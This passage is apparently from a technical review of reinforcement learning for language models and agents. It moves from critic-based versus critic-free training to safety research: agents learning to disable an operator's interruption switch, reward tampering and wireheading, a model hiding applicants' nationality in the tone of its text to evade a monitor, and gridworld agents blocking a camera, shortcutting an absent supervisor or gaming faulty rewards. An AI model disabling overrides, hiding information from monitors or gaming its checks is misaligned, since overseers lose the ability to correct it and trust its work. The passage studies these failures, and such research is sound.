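where $G$ is the return and $\hat{V}$ the critic's prediction. Suppose half the attempts succeed, so the returns have a variance of 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.7 for the attempts that succeed and 0.3 for the others leaves a variance of 0.09, and its explained variance is 0.64. If it instead predicts 0.8 or 0.2 at random, it adds its own variance of 0.09 to the original 0.25. Its explained variance is then −0.36, and simply subtracting the average return would be better.

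In a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps of training, while the policy's updates were noisy and its success rate unstable. To test whether the critic was responsible, Pan and colleagues added random noise to a well-trained critic in another game. Performance worsened as they added more noise, and with enough noise, learning failed completely. Replacing the critic with the average return early in training, or training the critic first, sped up learning.

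The EVPO method uses the critic when the critic's explained variance is positive and the average return otherwise. It had the highest success rate on each of the four tasks tested.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing) | 31% | 16% | 60% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 61% | 23% | 68% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 37% | 38% | 42% |

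PPO did much better than GRPO on the three tasks with many turns. The mathematics results are too close to rank the methods, because each is the best score reached during training and comes from only 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. EVPO has a proof that its advantage estimates are never noisier than those of either alternative, but the proof covers a single update under simplifying assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee a better final policy.

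### Batch size, length and cost

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single *batch size*, the number of attempts used for each update. Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They kept the policy update rule the same and changed the method for estimating advantages.

Their explanation separates two properties of an estimated gradient. Its *alignment* $c$ measures how closely its average points in the true direction, with 1 being perfect. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ measures how much individual estimates scatter around that average. With a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected agreement with the true direction is approximately

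$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Bigger batches shrink the noise term, but they can't raise the agreement above $c$. Suppose PPO has an alignment $c$ of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. With 100 attempts, PPO's agreement is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.45. With 10,000 attempts, PPO's agreement is about 0.80, close to its limit, and GRPO's is 0.98. The two methods have equal agreement at about 433 attempts.

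The researchers tested this account on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum, in which a program swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a jointed body run. In these tasks they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula closely predicted the measured agreement. In HalfCheetah, PPO's gradients were always less well aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, but less noisy at 66 of 90 checkpoints. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as HalfCheetah attempts grew from 5 actions to 200, because a single reward then covered many more choices.

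They also trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a four-billion-parameter model as a terminal agent that could take up to 64 turns. The table gives the smallest batch from which GRPO stayed ahead of PPO. Entries marked "level" instead give the smallest batch from which PPO no longer led, and in those cases the two tied at the largest batch. A larger $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping.

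| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | 65,536 | level at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | 4,096 | level at 16,384 | PPO stays ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | level at 256 | PPO stays ahead | PPO stays ahead |
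| Mathematics | 1,024 | level at 1,024 | level at 256 |
| Terminal agent | not tested | level at 2,048 | level at 2,048 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with 4 attempts per update and by 1.9 with 16. For terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 512 attempts. With 2,048, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

PPO also used less computing time when batches were small. For terminal agents, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 attempts per update scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 hours on H100 graphics processors. GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 hours to reach 32.9%. But with 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computing time. The PPO times leave out about 50 hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer training a single agent would have to add those hours, but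 the total of about 141 hours would still be less than half of GRPO's 342.

The results for terminal agents come from one training run per setting, so their error bars don't include the variation between runs. The critics also had access to the hidden tests and the desired final state. In mathematics, giving the critic similar extra information changed accuracy by less than a point, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for terminal agents. Their PPO rescaled advantages in every batch, which Qi and colleagues found harmful on a small dataset. Both methods also kept the same policy learning rate at every batch size. Better tuning of either method might move the crossover.

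### What credit within an answer costs

A developer can also assign credit to individual steps without a learned critic. Singh and colleagues tested this by cutting each answer at five points and having the model finish it four times from each point. They added the change in success rate between two cuts to the credit for the text between them. This change is a TD error that uses measured values instead of predicted ones.

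They did 1,668 training runs on six small models and wrote down their hypotheses for each study in advance. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the additional credit scored 1.5 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of the tokens the model generated. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the other method, and finished 14.3 points ahead. Generating a token takes less time than training on one, so GRPO's lead shrank to 7.8 points when both methods had equal training time.

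A simple critic eliminated most of the token use. It used linear regression to predict success from the model's internal activations, and the researchers tested two uses of it with 24 runs each. Using changes in its predictions to assign credit to each part of an answer scored 0.4 points below GRPO, while using it only as a baseline scored 0.7 points above. Both differences passed a test for equivalence within 2 points. The critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and both versions trailed GRPO slightly once the researchers accounted for this.

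These answers were at most 380 tokens long, and step-by-step credit should help least when answers are short. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search documents over many turns and periodically replace their history with a summary. A critic estimated the chance of success at each summary, and the agent made extra attempts from the points where they seemed likely to improve that estimate most. The TD error between summaries then trained the policy.

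A nine-billion-parameter model trained with this method answered 55.4% of questions correctly on a research benchmark, compared with 48.2% when trained with GRPO under a matched limit on generation. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.4 to about 12 points. On a test of legal reasoning the lead was 4.1 points, but with a 27-billion-parameter model it fell to 2.0, with an interval that includes zero. The main experiments compare the method with GRPO and with VinePPO, which uses sampled continuations instead of a critic, but not with ordinary PPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having a critic and how much from choosing where to make extra attempts.

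Tuning can matter as much as any of these choices. On one model, Singh and colleagues raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points just by doubling its learning rate. Several reported differences between methods are no bigger than that.

### The judgement of 2000

Sutton and his co-authors wrote in 2000 that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods with value functions. They had in mind systems that started with little or no skill, whereas a pretrained language model already solves some of its problems, and GRPO's group average is a far better baseline than none. For short answers and large batches, training without a critic now works as well as training with one and often uses fewer resources. Their judgement still holds for the terminal agents trained in small batches, and for HalfCheetah at 200 actions even with 65,536 attempts per update.

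Even in the control tasks, the evidence supports value functions more clearly than temporal-difference learning. Wei and colleagues also tried PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses its value function only as a baseline and never bootstraps. This version scored almost the same as the lightly bootstrapped one at every batch size. Under the stricter definition in Sutton and Barto's textbook, it has no critic.

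All these language-model comparisons used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and most used fewer than 10 billion. Larger models may start with better internal estimates of their own progress, which would make a critic easier to train, or they may already solve so many problems that a critic has less to add. The companies with the largest models could test these possibilities, but they have published little about how they estimate advantages. Their agents now work on tasks that take hours, where each attempt takes a lot of computation and a critic should be most useful.

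## What theory predicts about the behaviour of trained systems

Two systems trained on the same task with the same reward can behave differently because their learning rules differ. Some of these differences follow mathematically from whose actions the learner evaluates, how the update uses the reward, and how many steps back the credit for a reward reaches. The derivations usually assume a table with an entry for every state, or a system that has reached the optimum of its training objective. For neural networks, they therefore predict the direction in which training pushes behaviour, but the trained system may behave otherwise.

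### Exploration at the edge of a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares Sarsa, which takes its own exploration into account, with Q-learning, which does not, on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares in between are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Both learners move at random one time in ten.

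Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. One move in ten is random, and a quarter of the random moves go down, so the learner has a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten squares beside the cliff. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the expected penalty is about 2.5 per square, or about 25 for all ten. Walking one row higher takes only two more moves and makes a fall much rarer. Sarsa's values include the falls because it updates from the moves it actually makes. Q-learning's update assumes that the best move comes next, so its values for the squares on the edge leave out the falls.

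In the cliff-walking example, Q-learning earns less than Sarsa during training, even though it has found the better path. Zhong reran the example in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and found the same contrast.

Which path is safer depends on what happens after training. If the random moves stop, Q-learning's shorter path never leads to a fall. Sarsa would learn the same path if exploration fell gradually to zero. If random moves continue, for example because of a worn motor, Sarsa's path is better. On slippery ground, where a step forward sometimes ends in a slide over the edge, even Q-learning would learn to stay away from the edge, because the slide is a consequence of the action it chose.

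### Overrides during training

An operator who stops a robot also replaces the action it would have taken. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how this affects what the robot learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. But when it rains, which is half the time, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

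A learner is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once and gives the practical reason for wanting it: the learned policy should still be optimal if the interruptions stop.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The route through a corridor takes three steps, so it is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the start. A longer route takes five steps and is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. On half of all attempts through the corridor, an operator overrides the robot after its first step with the action "stop", which ends the attempt without reward. The operator never intervenes on the longer route.

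From that point in the corridor, going forward is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 0. Sarsa averages over the actions that actually follow, so it values entering the corridor at

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.405$$

and takes the longer route. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action and credits the failure to "stop", so its value is

$$0.9 \times \max(0.9,\ 0) = 0.81$$

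and it keeps entering the corridor. While the overrides continue, it earns only 0.405 on average, less than it would on the longer route.

If we add a switch that disables the operator's control and takes one step to press, the corridor takes four steps, including the press, and is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

| | Corridor | Corridor, after pressing the switch | Longer route | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
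| Sarsa | 0.405 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Press the switch |
| Q-learning | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Enter the corridor |

Sarsa learns to disable the override although no reward mentions the switch. For Q-learning, pressing it wastes a step.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their proof for Q-learning needs much the same conditions as the proof that Q-learning converges, including that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. If an operator always interrupted the learner in the same state, the learner would never find out what the action it was stopped from taking leads to. The proof therefore allows the probability of an interruption to rise towards 1, but only slowly.

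A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version updates towards an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. This brings its value for the corridor back to 0.81. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result, about averages over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being shut down.

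These results depend on how the software records an override. If it records "forward" on attempts where the operator imposed "stop", the failure counts as a consequence of going forward, as it does on the slippery ground. The value of going forward then falls to 0.45. Q-learning, too, then values the corridor at 0.405 and learns to avoid it or press the switch.

Whether a learner adapts to overrides depends on whether they appear in the equation its values end up satisfying, not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the modified Sarsa ignores overrides just as off-policy Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy, since it evaluates its own current policy.

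Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways a learner can adapt to overrides. It can change its situation, for example by pressing the switch, or change its policy so that the override doesn't happen. They illustrate the second with a supervisor who simulates the agent's policy before letting it act. The agent earns 2 for doing a real task properly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3. The policy with the highest actual reward behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Sarsa takes account of overrides on later steps but not of how its policy provokes them, so it avoids the real task. Q-learning exploits the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor catches it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably the best outcome despite the low reward, because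 it makes the flaw obvious.

A robot that damages its own motors changes which actions it can carry out. If its learning algorithm ignores such changes, the robot won't learn to avoid the damage.

### Where policy gradients fall

In the corridor example, policy gradients favour the longer route, as Sarsa does. The theorem of Sutton and colleagues weights each action by its expected return, which REINFORCE estimates from actual returns, and these already include the effect of the overrides. Attempts that enter the corridor return 0.81 or 0, averaging 0.405, while attempts on the longer route return 0.66, so the average update makes the longer route more likely. If the policy ever tries the switch, training will favour using it even more than taking the longer route.

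A critic doesn't change this if it learns from the same returns, as PPO's usually does. Under GRPO, if a supervisor cuts off an attempt and the attempt scores zero, that score counts against everything the model wrote before the interruption.

Developers could correct for the overrides by importance sampling. If the policy always goes forward in the corridor but the operator lets it do so only half the time, each completed attempt counts double and each overridden one counts as zero. The average is then $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.81 = 0.81$, the value without overrides. This requires knowing the probability of an override, and it fails if the operator always intervenes. Discarding the overridden attempts would also give 0.81 here, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. If the operator stepped in only when the robot was about to crash,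 the remaining attempts would make the corridor seem safer than it is.

The reasoning above covers overrides that depend only on where the robot is. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods in general can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on one artificial problem in which the override depends on the policy, favouring whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1. REINFORCE divided its probability about equally between the first two and earned −0.54 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa earned −0.46, while a method that searches over whole policies by trial and error earned 0.55.

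REINFORCE therefore doesn't always maximise the reward it receives. Its derivation assumes that the policy chooses the actions, but in this problem the mechanism chose them. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

A system can adapt to overrides without having reward as its goal, because training may have made the longer route more probable. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that many people misunderstand what reward does when they expect a capable enough reinforcement learner to pursue reward itself, if necessary by taking control of whatever delivers it.

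In the REINFORCE update, the reward only determines how far and in which direction the parameters move. The update doesn't require the policy to receive reward as an input or to represent it.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the robot's parameters so that it more reliably picks up rubbish when it sees it. Suppose the robot later becomes able to predict what the button does. Its training has never rewarded it for pressing the button, and it could predict that doing so would train it to press more and collect less rubbish. If its plans already aim at getting rubbish into bins, pressing the button would be a bad plan.

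Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. He claims that training doesn't produce such systems by default, not that they are impossible.

The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. He has since withdrawn this claim, in November 2022, as not true in general. A gradient update changes the parameters in whatever way would make the action more likely, and this need not involve the computation that produced the action. The revised text claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the learning algorithm doesn't plan with a model of the environment.

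Theorems showing that an algorithm converges to the policy with the most reward assume that the learner keeps trying every action. A robot that never presses its reward button gets no data about it, so the theorems don't imply that the robot will learn to seize the button, even if doing so would bring the most reward. They therefore don't contradict Turner, who adds that a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

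In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a much more worrying conclusion, but about a different kind of system. Their agent uses its rewards as evidence about what its goal is, and plans in an environment it doesn't fully know. Suppose it receives a large reward whenever it tidies a room. One hypothesis is that the goal is a tidy room, and another is that the goal is for the reward to be sent. Both predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the signal. So if the agent initially gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10%, that probability will still be 10% after a thousand tidy rooms.

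The agent could test the two hypotheses by interfering with the signal once. If it then receives a reward while the room is untidy, as only the second hypothesis predicts, it has a reason to take control of the signal permanently. Researchers call this *wireheading*. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. That conclusion also depends on how much the agent can do and whether people could stop it.

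Turner agrees that AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that plans explicitly to maximise reward, would seize control of its reward, but he knows of no reason to think that systems trained by reinforcement learning become like it. The disagreement is mainly about what training produces. If past rewards have already shaped what a system pursues, learning how the button works changes its predictions but not its aims. If the system is still uncertain about its goal and treats rewards as evidence about it, the same discovery can change the goal.

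Whether a planning agent has reason to tamper with its reward also depends on its design. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) studied when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning a useful step towards something else. An agent can gain by altering its reward mechanism if it plans for whatever reward that mechanism will later report, but it gains nothing by replacing its reward function if it judges every possible future by the present one.

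Another argument that trained systems will seek reward applies even to systems that don't reason about their goals. Training favours parameters that earn reward, so it may favour systems that aim at reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. If a maze contains one red object and reaching it is the only way to earn reward, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects as for seeking reward. He also pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around that.

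Training favours seeking reward and doing the intended task equally only if the two coincide throughout. Suppose a checker is wrong on 2% of problems, and on those it accepts only an answer the developers don't want. A system that always gives the intended answer averages a reward of 0.98, while one that works out what the checker will accept averages 1. The difference is small, but every such error favours the second system. Varied training may add to the effect. Turner acknowledged that if a system learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could reinforce computations about reward, while only writing sonnets would reinforce computations specific to sonnets. But he noted that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

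Selection also depends on what a network already represents. A small network trained only to solve mazes may never represent how it is scored, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of pretraining, so his argument seems least certain for language models, the systems people now most want to know about.

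A model may hard-code the answers to a set of tests because training rewarded that habit, even if it has no aim concerning reward, so gaming a checker doesn't settle whether trained systems seek reward. The LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the outcome a system acts to bring about from the metric used to judge its success in training. If training ends before release, only the outcome it pursues guides its behaviour in use. Rewards can still change what a system pursues if it keeps learning after release.

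### How far back credit reaches

A scheme with several steps usually includes at least one that brings no reward by itself. Training reinforces that step only if it gives the step credit for a later reward.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.6, and the program then earns 0.4 because the tests are hard to pass. Trivial tests earn 0.5, and the program then earns 1. Training on the total reward favours trivial tests, by 1.5 to 1.0. If the update for the first step uses only the first reward, training favours thorough tests, by 0.6 to 0.5, and provides no incentive to write trivial tests so that the program will pass them easily.

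A discount factor above zero only weakens the incentive to prepare a trick early. GRPO doesn't weaken it at all, because it gives each token that prepares the trick as much credit as each token of the final result.

With a horizon of one step, however, a system also has no incentive to take useful steps that pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed supplying the missing foresight from outside. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it trains each action to maximise only

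$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t,a_t) = r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that under ordinary reinforcement learning an agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while under MONA the incentive is limited to the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step. But in the corridor example, the robot would no longer have an incentive to press the switch, because its score for the first step would depend on whether the overseer approves of entering the corridor, not on whether anyone later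 stops the robot.

### The MONA experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. In ten runs of ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower measured reward but better code. The models tried trivial tests under both methods, but MONA didn't reinforce them.

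This setting is somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one case, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

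To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed at about the best possible without using nationality.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality covertly. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

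The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected the box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

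The benefit disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its rewrites. Asking better-informed judges could cause a similar problem. If the overseer took its estimates from a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score and raise the approval without the overseer learning why.

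### What a short horizon costs

In the two language-model settings, training with MONA lowered measured reward without losing anything the designers wanted, because the forgone reward would have come from cheating. That won't always be true. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. They expect MONA to achieve more than imitating people can, but their experiments don't measure how much useful performance would be lost on realistic long tasks.

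A compromise is to let credit reach back a fixed number of steps. This usually makes a system more capable but also gives it more opportunity to scheme, as the camera experiment showed. The right number depends on how large a step the overseer can judge reliably, and judging steps becomes harder as systems become more capable.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs. Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur, since a language model may have picked up a tendency to scheme before this training began. Cohen and colleagues also discuss myopia as a way to prevent reward tampering, but have concerns about it.

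In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still catch and correct most reward hacking. They recommended improving monitoring first. But they warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary long-horizon training unless developers could tolerate hidden reasoning, because the system may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to reward hack.

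## Experiments on small trained agents

Researchers can check whether neural networks behave as the theory predicts by training small ones in simple games. In these games, the researchers set every reward and can repeat the training with one thing changed.

### Interruptions and faulty rewards on a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of grids of at most ten squares by ten, each posing one safety problem. The agent usually earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and it loses 1 point for each step. Every grid also has a hidden score that reflects what the designers want. The researchers trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each: A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN.

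In the off-switch grid, the way to the goal leads through a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A button off to the side disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour past the button as 12, so they earn 42 and 38 if the agent isn't frozen. A frozen agent ends with −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

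A2C learned to press the button that disabled interruptions and Rainbow did not, as the theory of interruptions predicts. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated on the action the interruption forced instead of the one its network had chosen. They also turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step targets because those would have made it partly on-policy.

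A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways, so a cleaner test changed only the update rule. In a grid, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but drinking makes nine in ten of its later moves random. With the Q-learning update, Rainbow drank the whisky. Q-learning calculated the agent's values as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards, so drinking seemed to add 5 points without any drawback. With the Sarsa update, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

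The agents also differed in a room where an opponent hides a reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seems less likely to choose. A2C learned to choose almost at random, which is the best strategy. Rainbow takes the action with the highest value except when exploring, and it learned to walk into a wall until a random move took it to one of the boxes. This worked fairly well until the training schedule reduced exploration to 1% of moves.

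In four other grids, A2C and Rainbow failed in the same way.

| Grid | What earned reward | What the designers wanted | What both agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reaching the goal quickly | Leave a box where the agent can move it back | Push the box into a corner |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, with a fine for a short cut only if a supervisor is present | Never take the short cut | Take it when the supervisor is absent |
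| Boat race | Entering an arrow square clockwise | Complete laps | Move back and forth over one arrow |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Water the tomatoes | Stand where a bucket over the head makes them all look watered |

In the side-effects grid, pushing the box into the corner earns 45 points and moving it aside earns 43, but the hidden scores are 35 and 43. An algorithm that only maximises the visible reward would therefore push the box into the corner. Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither method can detect a faulty reward. The choice of method affected the results when the problem concerned whose actions the learner evaluates, but not when the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour.

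### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using the platform game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The player starts at the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

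Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right and going for the coin had earned the same reward, so the agents had no data that would lead them to learn one rather than the other.

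This differs from a plain loss of skill. In another of the gridworld tests, Leike and colleagues moved a bridge over lava by one square, and both agents behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path $\tau$. One treats it as the work of an agent heading for some goal, and the other as the output of a fixed rule that responds to whatever is in front of it. If the two start out equally likely, then

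$$P(\text{goal-directed} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)}$$

where $p_{\text{agent}}$ averages over possible goals and $p_{\text{rule}}$ over possible rules. On a small grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position scored above 99.9%, while paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start scored about 7%. The researchers constructed these paths by hand to check the definition. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun "goal" describes how the agents behave, without establishing that they represent one.

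Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, reproduced the original failure and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without rewards, went for the coin, while a standard agent did not.

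Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and designers can only vary the features they think of.

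Two more experiments show what agents learn when the training leaves a choice open:

- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had never distinguished colour from shape.
- Agents rewarded for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what they were carrying.

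Keys had been useful in training, and they gave the agents more frequent signs of progress than chests did. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the agents learned to pursue keys.

In CoinRun, PPO's actor and critic learned different wrong goals. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to other places, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed them would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall and continued right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. In training, a level ended at the coin beside the wall, so the actor had never been on the other side.

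A developer who inspects the critic to find out what a policy is pursuing could therefore get the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues point out that the policy might misgeneralise even if the critic had learned the true values. All their game experiments used PPO, so they don't show whether a purely value-based learner such as DQN would be more or less prone to this failure.

### Plans inside a model-free network

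Model-free methods such as PPO and Q-learning don't plan, but studies of the puzzle game Sokoban show that at least some networks trained with model-free methods do more than react to what they see.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks in these studies follow a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. They have memory and repeat their computation several times before each move, but they have no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Guez and colleagues found that their network solved more levels if it had to wait before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

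Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

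A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after changes of similar size based on random probes.

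| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random probe | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random probe | 32% | 31% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the network acts on these representations. The plans also became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps, and they emerged in training at about the same time as the network became able to benefit from waiting.

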